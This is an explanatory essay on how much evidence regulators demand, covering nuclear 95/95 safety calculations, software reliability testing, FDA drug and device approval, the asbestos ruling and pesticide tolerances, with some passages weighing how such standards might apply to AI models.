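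The engineers have to choose the number of runs in advance, because trying again after a disappointing result lowers the confidence, just as it does with a zero-failure test.

A 95/95 statement that covers several results also needs more runs. Some accidents might produce too much heat and others too much oxidation, so a different slice of the possible outcomes can lie above each reported value. With 59 runs, the confidence that 95% of outcomes stay below both reported values could be as low as 80%. Two results need 93 runs and three need 124. These are the same numbers as before because reporting the second-hottest run also leaves two slices of outcomes above the reported value, one between the two hottest runs and one above the hottest. The NRC's guide allows a shortcut if a company can show that meeting the temperature limit makes meeting the other limits at least as likely.

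According to *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse has applied the method to large pipe breaks at a significant number of operating plants.

### What each 95 means

At least 95% of the results that the program could produce for the accident should be no hotter than the reported value. Statisticians call this share the coverage. The 95% confidence means that if the engineers repeated the whole set of 59 runs many times, at least 95% of the sets would give a value high enough to cover 95% of those results.

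Extra runs can raise the confidence almost to 100%, but they don't change the temperatures the accident could reach. After a million runs, the engineers would know the 95th-percentile temperature almost exactly, but 5% of the possible outcomes would still be hotter than that.

The calculation assumes that the pipe has already broken, so that 5% is not the overall chance of disaster. If such a break happened once in 100,000 reactor-years and 5% of breaks overheated the cladding, the cladding would overheat once in 2 million reactor-years. The cladding could also exceed 2,200°F by a few degrees without the core melting.

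The criterion allows more risk when the accident is more common. Small breaks are more likely than large ones, but the NRC's guide applies the same 95% to both. The guide argues that in a small break, errors in the calculation matter much less than whether the equipment works and whether the operators recognise what is happening. That is a good reason not to spend years refining the calculation, but it also means that the NRC learns less from a 95/95 result about small breaks.

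### What neither 95 covers

Suppose the program calculates every temperature at the invented plant 200°F too low. In reality, 6.7% of outcomes would exceed 2,200°F, and the plant should fail the criterion. But the engineers would see the same results as before, and ten thousand more runs would have the same error.

Engineers look for such mistakes by comparing the program with experiments. In *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, Boyack, Duffey and colleagues outline a method for judging whether a program suits the accident and how uncertain its results are. Most test rigs are much smaller than a reactor and use electrically heated rods instead of nuclear fuel, so someone has to judge how well the results apply to a reactor. The NRC expects some errors to be found later. An owner who finds one that changes the calculated temperature by more than 50°F must report it within 30 days.

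The input ranges could also be wrong. If the engineers believe a pump always delivers at least 90% of its rated flow, none of their runs will include a pump that delivers 70%. The runs also leave out any accident that nobody listed. At Three Mile Island, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. A calculation that assumed the water kept flowing could have met the 95/95 criterion and still given no warning of that accident.

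Meeting the criterion also doesn't show that the limits themselves are right. In 2016, NRC staff asked the commissioners to approve a revised rule (McCree 2016, *Draft Final Rule*). In 2022, Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC to drop the temperature and oxidation limits. The text in force in July 2026 still contained both limits and listed no amendment after 2007.

### Failures too rare to test for

A 95/95 claim needs only 59 runs because it allows one outcome in 20 to break the limit. Civil aviation authorities are far stricter and want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to happen less than once in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not extravagant, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and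 each aircraft has many critical systems.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and the zero-failure formula requires about three times that much testing for 95% confidence. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, or about 114,000 years with ten copies running at once.

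Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from a Bayesian calculation, which starts with an observer's beliefs and updates them as evidence arrives. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge and sees a program run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. An observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before expecting an even chance of a billion more.

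Faster testing shortens the time needed for systems that handle inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handles one input a day and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to 1.3 years. A flight-control computer handles about ten inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. In a 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests practical, but they thought this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that checks the results is correct. AI developers face the same problem when they send a model millions of test requests.

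Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't save enough time either, because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the test record of one small program and estimated that reaching the target would require removing 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

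### How far does earlier evidence help?

A regulator usually has some evidence about a system before it is tested. The company may have built similar systems before, and careful development is some evidence of a good product. But a good record supports only a modest conclusion. If all ten of a company's earlier projects met their targets and the new project resembles them, Laplace's rule of succession gives it an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its own target.

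Conservative Bayesian inference combines such evidence with test results. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could justify that much detail. In the conservative method, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation assumes the least favourable probabilities consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose an assessor wants 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. From the way engineers built it, she is already 90% sure that it fails at most once in 10,000. In the worst case consistent with that belief, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is just above 1 in 1,000. After *n* clean trials, her confidence in the claim is at least

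0.9 × 0.9999^*n* / (0.9 × 0.9999^*n* + 0.1 × 0.999^*n*).

This reaches 95% after 830 trials, compared with 2,995 for the zero-failure formula, which doesn't use what she already knew. If she had started only 50% sure, she would have needed 3,270 trials. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) makes a similar comparison for driverless cars, where using prior knowledge reduces the miles needed from 275 million to 69 million.

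The comparison changes if the cars cause deaths during the test. Suppose they cause 43, about as many as one would expect over 5 billion miles if they were 20% safer than human drivers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds that the conservative method then requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the others, and defends the extra miles as necessary to avoid hidden optimism.

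The method does much less for extremely rare failures. In the second row below, the assessor is 90% sure at the start that the system fails at most once in 10 billion hours:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Zero-failure formula | Conservative method, starting 90% sure of a rate ten times lower |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 failure in 1,000 trials | 2,995 trials | 830 trials |
| Less than 1 failure in a billion hours | 342,000 years | 95,000 years |

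Even after a century of testing without a failure, an assessor could be 95% sure only if she had been 94.996% sure beforehand. Nearly all of her confidence would come from her opinion of the design rather than from the test.

The word "conservative" can also mislead. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* stresses that the worst case depends on the claim, so assumptions that are pessimistic for one claim may not be pessimistic for another. The calculation above also assumes that the trials are independent.

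### Can backup systems make up the difference?

Engineers often reach very low hardware failure rates by combining several less reliable parts. The same approach for software is to have three teams write separate versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If each version is wrong once in a million inputs, and the versions fail independently, at least two will be wrong on the same input only about three times in a trillion.

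However, separate teams don't make independent mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so a case that confuses one team is likely to confuse another.

Testers can't easily measure how often very reliable versions fail together. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, joint failures would occur roughly once in several billion hours. If joint failures actually occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none. The testers might then conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability several hundred times over.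 Backup systems make failures rarer, but estimates of how much rarer still rest mostly on judgement.

### Setting a target that evidence can support

One response is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to claim that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate safety equipment. But the requirement for the protection system of the UK EPR, a proposed reactor, was one failure in a billion demands, 100 times stricter than at Sizewell B.

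The aviation industry responded differently. Its software guidelines relied on good development practice and set no numerical requirement for software errors, because the industry had concluded that the available methods could not support one. Some engineers want better practices than the guidelines require but also reject numerical requirements, which they think waste resources and tempt people to deceive themselves. Others defend the guidelines by arguing that nobody could demonstrate an extremely low failure rate anyway. Littlewood and Strigini object that the authorities still wanted such a rate and had only stopped asking anyone to demonstrate it.

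Littlewood and Strigini's objection seems sound. Good practice may well produce software that fails less than once in a billion hours, but until the aircraft have flown for a very long time, nobody can tell it apart from software that fails once in 10 million hours. They would rather the authorities admit this and decide openly whether to accept the system with limited confidence, relax the requirement for its first years in service, or refuse it.

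## How much proof must the developer of a drug or medical device supply?

A drug company can give a new medicine to thousands of volunteers and count the results, whereas nobody can break the largest pipe in a working reactor to see what happens. Section 505(d) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to refuse a new drug unless the company shows that it is safe and that it works. Because drugs can be tested directly, the law also specifies the kind of experiment needed to show that a drug works.

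### Safety and effectiveness

Until 1962 a company had to show only that its drug was safe. Congress then added effectiveness, after two years of hearings on misleading claims and high prices, as FDA's *Providing Clinical Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1998) recounts. A company must supply "substantial evidence", which the Act defines as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The evidence must be good enough for such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug does what its label claims. (Judges use the phrase "substantial evidence" for a different and looser test of an agency's findings.)

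Under FDA regulations, an adequate trial needs a comparison group, a fair way of assigning patients to treatments, a reliable measure of how they respond and a suitable statistical analysis. It also needs precautions against bias, such as not telling patients or doctors who is getting the drug.

The Act is much less specific about safety. The company must have tested the drug by "all methods reasonably applicable". The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lets FDA refuse a drug if the results show that it is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. Neither text specifies how much harm a safe drug may do.

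Every drug has side effects, so FDA calls a drug safe when its benefits outweigh its risks for the use on the label. A medicine that damages the immune system might be safe for treating leukaemia but unsafe for hay fever. FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) adds that a riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit, so the proof of benefit that FDA wants depends on the risk.

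### Why FDA asked for two trials

The Act contains no percentage. By convention, a trial succeeds if a useless drug would have had at most a 2.5% chance, or 1 in 40, of looking that good by luck. If two trials are independent, a useless drug passes both with probability

1/40 × 1/40 = 1/1,600.

The FDA long held that Congress generally wanted at least two trials, "each convincing on its own". It based this view on the plural "investigations" in the Act and on a Senate report.

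The figure of 1 in 1,600 applies only if the company runs just two trials. If it ran five trials of a useless drug and submitted the best two, the chance that both had succeeded would be about 1 in 168. FDA therefore considers all the relevant trials, and a well-run trial that finds no effect can weaken the evidence from the successful ones.

A second trial also protects against misleading results that aren't due to chance, such as those caused by a biased investigator, an unusual hospital or fraud. An exact copy of the first trial could repeat its flaws, so FDA thinks two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than two identical ones.

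How much a second trial helps depends on how many of the drugs that companies test really work. Suppose a trial detects a working drug 80% of the time:

| Share of tested drugs that work | Share of passing drugs that are useless, one trial | Share of passing drugs that are useless, two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

The extra protection has a cost, because 80 of every 100 working drugs would pass one trial but only 64 would pass both.

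### From two trials towards one

Since 1992, FDA has granted accelerated approval to some drugs based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit patients would notice. The company must then run further trials to verify the benefit. FDA still requires substantial evidence, but the company proves an easier claim, such as that the drug shrinks tumours. Until the later trials finish, the conclusion that patients will also live longer rests on judgement.

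In 1997 Congress allowed FDA to accept one adequate trial plus "confirmatory evidence". FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2019) still described two trials as the general requirement, but it said that one large trial at many hospitals could be as convincing as two smaller ones, mainly where the drug had a very persuasive effect on death or serious illness and a second trial would be impractical or unethical. By 2024, 66% of the new drugs that FDA's main drug centre approved had a single supporting trial, according to figures in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*.

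In February 2026, Martin Makary, then FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, went further. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), they announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default. They accepted that a second trial cuts false positives from 250 to 6 in 10,000 for inert substances. But they argued that companies now choose drugs based on an understanding of the biology, and that a second trial can cost $30 million to $150 million. They kept the option of requiring more trials where a drug's mechanism is unclear or the outcome is a surrogate.

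Many of the responses to the FDA's shift to single pivotal trials concerned how the agency announced it. Peter Pitts, a former FDA official, said in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) that a two-page opinion piece could not replace a detailed explanation. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the approach reasonable but also wanted more detail. On the policy itself, Deva Puranam, a former drug industry executive, warned in European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals* that regulators could mistake outlier results for breakthroughs.

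The draft guidance of June 2026 is more careful than the article. It describes two ways to rely on one trial. In the first, strong confirmatory evidence supports an ordinary trial, such as earlier trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. In the second, the trial itself is highly persuasive, and early-stage research is enough to confirm it. FDA warns that if a drug had little chance of working, the usual 2.5% threshold may let through too many false positives. A single trial would need a threshold of 0.0625% to protect against chance results as well as two trials do (top row of the table), and it would still be exposed to any flaw in its design.

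FDA may also accept a threshold weaker than 2.5% for a drug that treats a deadly disease with no good alternative, because rejecting or delaying an effective drug would then do great harm. Kaplow would approve of this reasoning, although FDA insists that the legal standard stays the same.

Lawyers disagree about whether the draft makes one trial the default. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) interprets it that way and suggests that FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) finds no explicit endorsement of a default. Makary and Prasad have both since left FDA. In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that other journal articles by the two men were not FDA policy, according to Al-Faruque's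 *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* (2026). The draft is therefore a safer guide than the February article, but FDA had not finalized it by late August. Whether or not FDA finalizes it, the company must still prove that its drug works.

### The diabetes limits

FDA's limits on the heart risks of new diabetes drugs followed a dispute over rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia. FDA had approved the drug in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic pooled 42 trials and estimated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3% to 98%, so the trials were consistent with anything from almost no increase to nearly doubled odds. Most of the trials were small or short, and they were not designed to study heart attacks.

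In December 2008, the FDA told companies to compare the rates of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths between patients on a new diabetes drug and a comparison group. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' rates had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The limits of 1.8 and 1.3 set the risk tolerance, and the confidence interval sets the standard of proof. Because a 95% interval leaves a 2.5% probability above its upper end, passing required 97.5% confidence that the true ratio was below the limit.

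Suppose three trials of a drug all estimate a ratio of 1.10, or a 10% higher rate. With groups of equal size, the upper end of the interval is roughly

1.10 × e^(1.96 × 2/√*d*),

where *d* is the total number of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in the trial.

| Events in the trial | 95% confidence interval | Below 1.8? | Below 1.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.63 to 1.92 | No | No |
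| 100 | 0.74 to 1.63 | Yes | No |
| 600 | 0.94 to 1.29 | Yes | Yes |

The drug looks equally risky in all three trials. The smallest trial fails because it leaves too much doubt, and a company could fix that by running a larger trial. A company whose drug really doubled the risk could not expect to pass by adding patients, since the risk ratio in a larger trial would probably be close to 2.

The stricter limit requires a trial about five times as large. To give a drug with no effect on the heart a 90% chance of passing, a trial needs about 122 events for the 1.8 limit and about 611 for the 1.3 limit. If 2% of patients have an event each year, that means following about 6,100 patients for a year to meet the 1.8 limit and 30,600 to meet the 1.3 limit. The two stages let patients have a new drug before the larger trial was complete. The reactor at Lagoona Beach also received permission in stages,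 but nobody was exposed to radiation during construction, whereas diabetes patients were taking the drug during the second stage.

The ratio covered only the harms that FDA had chosen to count. In a 2013 trial of the diabetes drug saxagliptin, the ratio was 1.00 and the upper end of the interval was 1.12, so the drug passed easily. But patients taking it went to hospital for heart failure 27% more often, and heart failure was not part of the main measure. Another of the large trials, published in 2015, found a benefit that a small trial of blood sugar would probably have missed: the drug empagliflozin cut cardiovascular deaths by 38%.

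The FDA severely restricted rosiglitazone in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after experts re-examined a large trial and found no increase in heart attacks.

In March 2020, FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance because the completed trials had not shown that the newer drugs raised the risk of heart attacks or strokes. It proposed draft guidance calling for at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with a new drug, including 1,500 patients treated for at least a year and 500 for at least two. The draft also sets minimum numbers of older patients and of patients with kidney or heart disease. It covers more kinds of harm than the 2008 guidance, but it replaces the level of risk that the evidence had to exclude with a minimum amount of evidence. At an event rate of 2% a year, 4,000 patient-years would produce about 80 events among patients taking the drug, far too few to rule out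 a risk ratio of 1.3.

### "Reasonable assurance" for medical devices

Makers of the riskiest medical devices, such as heart valves, must show "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". 21 CFR 860.7 gives this phrase a different meaning from the similarly worded nuclear standard. A device meets the safety requirement when its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, provided that users have adequate instructions and warnings. It meets the effectiveness requirement when it will give "clinically significant results" to a significant portion of the patients it is for.

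A medical device can be safer in the legal sense because patients need it, which is not true of a reactor. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court gave the example of a heart pump for children, which FDA had allowed under a special procedure for rare conditions. Fewer than half of the children using it survived, but their chances might have been even worse without it.

The device rule is also more flexible than drug law about evidence. Besides well-controlled trials, it accepts partially controlled studies, well-documented case histories and reports of significant experience with a device already on sale, but not isolated case reports or unsupported opinion. This flexibility makes sense for a device whose effects are visible at once, or one that a surgeon cannot secretly replace with a dummy. It also leaves more to the judgment of FDA's reviewers.

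Most devices don't have to pass this test. Their makers usually either need no clearance or have to show only that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Over a series of such clearances, small changes can add up to a device very different from the original.

### Could AI developers run the same kind of trial?

Proposals for an "FDA for AI" have become common. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued for FDA-style oversight of general-purpose models in 2023. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in 2024 and found several problems with applying it to AI, including the difficulty of defining the product.

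Drug trials work partly because their participants can resemble the patients who will later take the drug. A company testing whether its model would help anyone build a biological weapon cannot recruit a representative sample of future terrorists. Attackers also change their methods when they learn what the safeguards stop, a problem that a trial of an arthritis drug does not face.

A drug has a label that gives its use and dose, and a pill made next year contains the same molecule as the pill in the trial. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses. Its developer may update it every few weeks, and a customer can connect it to tools that the developer never tested. A trial might support a claim about one version of the model in one setting, but it is much weaker evidence about the next version.

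Supporters of an FDA-style approach can answer that drug regulation copes with all of these problems to some degree. Doctors legally prescribe drugs for uses that are not on the label. Flu vaccines change most years without a new full-scale trial. FDA approves antibiotics even though bacteria adapt to them. In its 2015 guidance on abuse-deterrent opioids, FDA also asks for a form of adversarial testing, in which laboratories try to crush, dissolve and otherwise defeat the pills' protections. For AI-based medical devices, a 2022 law lets FDA approve a plan for future updates, so that the maker doesn't need a new approval for each one.

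They can also point out that Congress required well-controlled investigations in 1962, but FDA did not publish its first rule describing them until 1970. If Congress had waited for everyone to agree on how to test a drug, companies would have had less reason to develop the methods. AI developers might likewise get better at measuring danger once they needed the results to sell a model.

This is a good argument for requiring developers to run experiments, agree with the regulator in advance on what would count as success, and report failures. It is a less convincing reason to expect the confidence that a drug trial gives. Opioid makers can test a pill against every crushing method they know, but they cannot calculate the chance that someone will invent another.

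Some AI claims would fit the diabetes rule quite well. Suppose a developer asks 200 people without scientific training to attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a weapon. Half are randomly assigned to use the model, and the rest may use only the internet. If 12 succeed with the model and 10 without it, the difference is not statistically significant, and the developer might say that the model gives no meaningful help. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.54 to 2.65, so the model could have more than doubled the success rate. A regulator that required the upper end of the interval to be below 1.8 would reject the claim and ask for a larger trial.

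Even a much larger trial would measure only how the model helped those volunteers with that task. It could also miss rare disasters. Drug regulators usually approve a drug after tests on a few thousand people, too few to reveal a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, and rely on later reports to find it. They can change the label or withdraw the drug after a limited number of injuries. A regulator could handle many harms from AI the same way, but not if the first serious failure might kill thousands of people.

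The benefit-risk test is the part of drug law least suited to harms such as those from a weapon built with a model's help. A cancer patient who accepts a dangerous drug is also the person it might save, but the weapon's victims may never have used the model or agreed to the risk. For them, a minimum level of protection like the one in nuclear law seems fairer than a judgment that the benefits to other people were large enough.

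## How much proof do chemical and pesticide laws demand from manufacturers?

A company has to test a new drug on people before selling it. For a new solvent or flame retardant, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 only required the company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before manufacture and submit whatever safety data it already had. The EPA could extend the review by another 90 days. If it took no action by the end of the review, the company could start production.

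The EPA could require tests only by issuing a formal rule. To justify the rule, it had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that large amounts of it would reach people or the environment. Evidence of risk is hard to find without tests, so critics called this a catch-22. Companies also had little reason to test voluntarily, because a good result brought almost no benefit and a bad one could lead to regulation.

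About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market, and they could stay there unless the EPA made a case against them.

### The asbestos ban

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, and breathing its dust can cause lung cancer. The EPA began work on a rule in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it counted lives saved in the future for less, and cost $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued and won in the Fifth Circuit in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

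The standard of proof looked easy to meet, because the Act required only "a reasonable basis to conclude" that asbestos presented an unreasonable risk. The court had to accept the EPA's findings if they rested on substantial evidence in the judicial-review sense, which the judges described as "something less than the weight of the evidence". The judges did not doubt that asbestos was dangerous, and they let the EPA treat all types of fibre as equally harmful. The ban failed because of the other things the EPA had to show.

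The Act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately, and listed options from warning notices to a complete ban. The EPA had weighed a ban against no further regulation, and its five versions of the ban differed only in their dates. The court said the EPA should have started with the mildest option and calculated the costs and benefits of each. The EPA had thought this unnecessary because no level of exposure was free of risk, but the court replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk.

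The EPA had also failed to study the substitutes. Brakes and similar parts accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the ban was meant to prevent, and the court thought the EPA's evidence was strongest there. But the EPA had not estimated how many more fatal crashes asbestos-free replacement brakes might cause in older vehicles, despite credible evidence that they could cause more. One likely substitute for asbestos in water pipes was PVC, which manufacturers make from a known carcinogen.

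The court was most scornful about the cost of the smaller bans:

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

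The EPA's totals for the whole ban work out at only $2.2 million to $5.4 million per life, which makes the agency look less reckless than these figures do. The EPA had also counted benefits for thirteen years, although a 20-year-old starting work would still have been at risk for more than thirty years after the calculation ended. The court blamed the EPA for choosing such a short period and would not let it justify the costs by pointing to lives it hadn't counted.

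The ruling is persuasive on shingles but harder to defend on brakes for new cars. That part of the ban appeared reasonable to the judges, since most new cars already had asbestos-free brakes, but they struck it down too because the EPA had not fully evaluated milder options.

A few products, including flooring felt, stayed banned, as did any new use of asbestos, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*. Many people came to believe that the Act had no practical force (Rothschild, 2024). The EPA did not try to ban another chemical under the Act before Congress rewrote it in 2016.

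### Which burdens moved in 2016

Under the amended Act, in the U.S. Code, nobody may manufacture a new chemical until the EPA has reviewed it and reached one of three kinds of finding:

- The chemical presents an unreasonable risk. The EPA must then restrict or prohibit it.
- The EPA has too little information to judge, or the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or large amounts will reach people or the environment. The EPA must issue an order with whatever limits are necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk.
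- The chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". The company may start production.

The EPA cannot consider cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. If the EPA misses its deadline, it normally has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for a decision.

| Question | 1976 Act | Since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the EPA does not decide on a new chemical in time? | The company may start production | The company must wait |
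| Does cost affect whether a risk is unreasonable? | Yes | No |
| Must every new chemical go through a standard set of safety tests? | No | No |
| Who must make the case against a chemical already on sale? | The EPA | The EPA |
| Must the EPA show that no milder restriction would work? | Yes | No, but it must consider the costs of a restriction |

The reform requires less of companies than it may seem to. EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act* describes the new requirement as "an affirmative finding on the safety" of each chemical, but the EPA, not the company, must make that finding. A company must submit only what it knows or can reasonably find out. The EPA can now order tests without writing a rule, although the U.S. Code requires it to determine first that it needs the information. Oddly, the wording is stricter for test marketing than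 for full production. To get a test-marketing exemption, a company must satisfy the EPA that the chemical "will not present any unreasonable risk", whereas full production requires only a finding that such a risk is unlikely.

The second kind of finding could be useful to an AI regulator. When the evidence is inadequate, the EPA can allow limited production while the company runs more tests, instead of approving or refusing outright. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer offer a model to a few hundred vetted users until better evidence was available.

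The EPA has regularly missed its 90-day deadline. A law firm argued in Bloomberg Environment in 2018 that the new reviews were keeping greener chemicals off the market and so prolonging the use of older, often less sustainable ones. This is a real drawback of requiring proof only for new chemicals, since a delay helps the older product whether or not it is safer. Faster action against dangerous old chemicals would also reduce this problem.

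In March 2024 the EPA used its new powers to ban chrysotile asbestos, the only kind that American companies still imported. In June 2025 it told a court that it would reconsider the ban, but dropped that plan a month later. In September 2025 it proposed to judge each use of an existing chemical separately, rather than the chemical as a whole, and to take workers' protective equipment into account. The legal test would still be "unreasonable risk", but a risk that is unreasonable for a worker without a respirator may look acceptable if the EPA assumes that all workers wear one.

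### From a harmless dose to a legal limit

Pesticide law sets a higher standard. The EPA fixes a "tolerance", the most residue a food may legally contain, for each pesticide on each food. Since the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, the U.S. Code has allowed a tolerance only if the EPA determines that there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure". Aggregate exposure includes residues in all foods and drinking water and exposure from other sources, such as a sprayed lawn, but not exposure at work.

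The phrase resembles the nuclear regulator's "reasonable assurance", but Congress gave more guidance on its meaning. In a 1996 report, a U.S. House committee said that if a harm has a safe dose, people's exposure should be at least 100 times lower than the dose that had no observable effect on animals. If a harm has no known safe dose, as the EPA assumes for many cancers, the added lifetime risk should be at most one in a million, estimated with cautious assumptions. Neither number is in the statute, but the committee wrote that any later interpretation should protect the public at least as well, and that the EPA should have to demonstrate this.

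Suppose that 5 milligrams of a pesticide per kilogram of body weight per day is the highest dose that has no effect on rats. Toxicologists divide it by ten because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. The 1996 Act adds another factor of ten for infants and children, unless reliable data show that a different margin would be safe. The permitted dose is then

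5 / (10 × 10 × 10) = 0.005 milligrams per kilogram per day.

A child who weighs 15 kilograms could take in up to 0.075 milligrams a day. If she gets 0.04 milligrams from apples, the apples alone are within the limit. But if she also gets 0.01 from drinking water and 0.03 from playing on a treated lawn, the total is 0.08, and the EPA would have to reduce at least one of the three.

The manufacturer could also supply reliable studies showing that children are no more sensitive than adults, which would allow the EPA to drop the extra factor. The child's limit would then rise to 0.75 milligrams, more than nine times what she takes in. Under the statute, the factor partly accounts for the "completeness of the data", so a company that hasn't studied children gets a stricter limit until it does. The assessors at Sizewell B allowed for their doubts about its software in much the same way.

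These factors of ten are rough conventions, not confidence levels. Nobody calculated that dividing by ten protects 95% or 99% of children, and a chemical could still harm children who are 50 times as sensitive to it as the average adult. The advantage of the factors is that anyone can check whether the EPA applied them. Residents near Oyster Creek could not check the finding of reasonable assurance in this way.

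The 1996 Act lets the EPA consider a pesticide's benefits in a few cases. The agency may keep an existing tolerance that exceeds the normal cancer limit if the pesticide protects consumers from a greater danger, or if losing it would significantly disrupt the food supply. The committee imagined a pesticide that could protect peanuts and corn from aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces. Even then, the lifetime risk may be at most twice the normal limit, a cap that drug law doesn't have.

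### The zero-risk rule for cancer

Before 1996, a pesticide that caused cancer in animals could be legal on a fresh tomato and illegal in tomato paste. For raw crops, the EPA could weigh the risk against the need for an "adequate, wholesome, and economical food supply". For processed foods in which the residue became more concentrated, it had to apply the 1958 Delaney clause, under which no additive counts as safe if it is found to cause cancer in people or animals.

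The clause set the acceptable risk at zero but required little evidence of danger to people. A sound animal study could be enough for a ban, even if the risk to anyone eating the food was trivial. In 1988 the EPA tried to exempt cancer risks below one in a million, but a court ruled that the clause allowed no exceptions. The House committee estimated that revoking all the tolerances in question would affect about 100 crops, though the EPA thought many of those tolerances posed a negligible risk.

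The old rules were also weak where the clause did not apply. The National Academies found in 1993 that tolerances were "not based primarily on health considerations". They came mainly from manufacturers' field trials, which measured how much pesticide normal farming left on a crop. A farmer who followed the instructions would almost always meet the limit, but that did not show that residue at the limit was safe to eat.

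Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney clause in 1996 but left similar rules in place for food additives and dyes. In January 2025 the FDA relied on the rule for dyes to withdraw approval of Red No. 3, which caused cancer in male rats through a process that, according to the agency, does not occur in people. A zero-risk rule makes the regulator treat a remote risk exactly like a serious one, though defenders can say that it is easy to apply and that companies cannot bargain over it. A rule against any AI model that ever gave a dangerous answer would also treat remote and serious risks alike.

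### Who loses when the evidence on a pesticide is disputed?

American farmers had used the insecticide chlorpyrifos since 1965. In 2007 two environmental groups petitioned the EPA to revoke all tolerances (legal residue limits) for it, arguing that residues within those limits could damage children's developing brains. Evidence accumulated from experiments on rats and mice and studies of children exposed in the womb. In 2015 the EPA proposed to revoke the tolerances because it could not find them safe. In 2017 it instead denied the petition and deferred the safety question to a review that could last until 2022.

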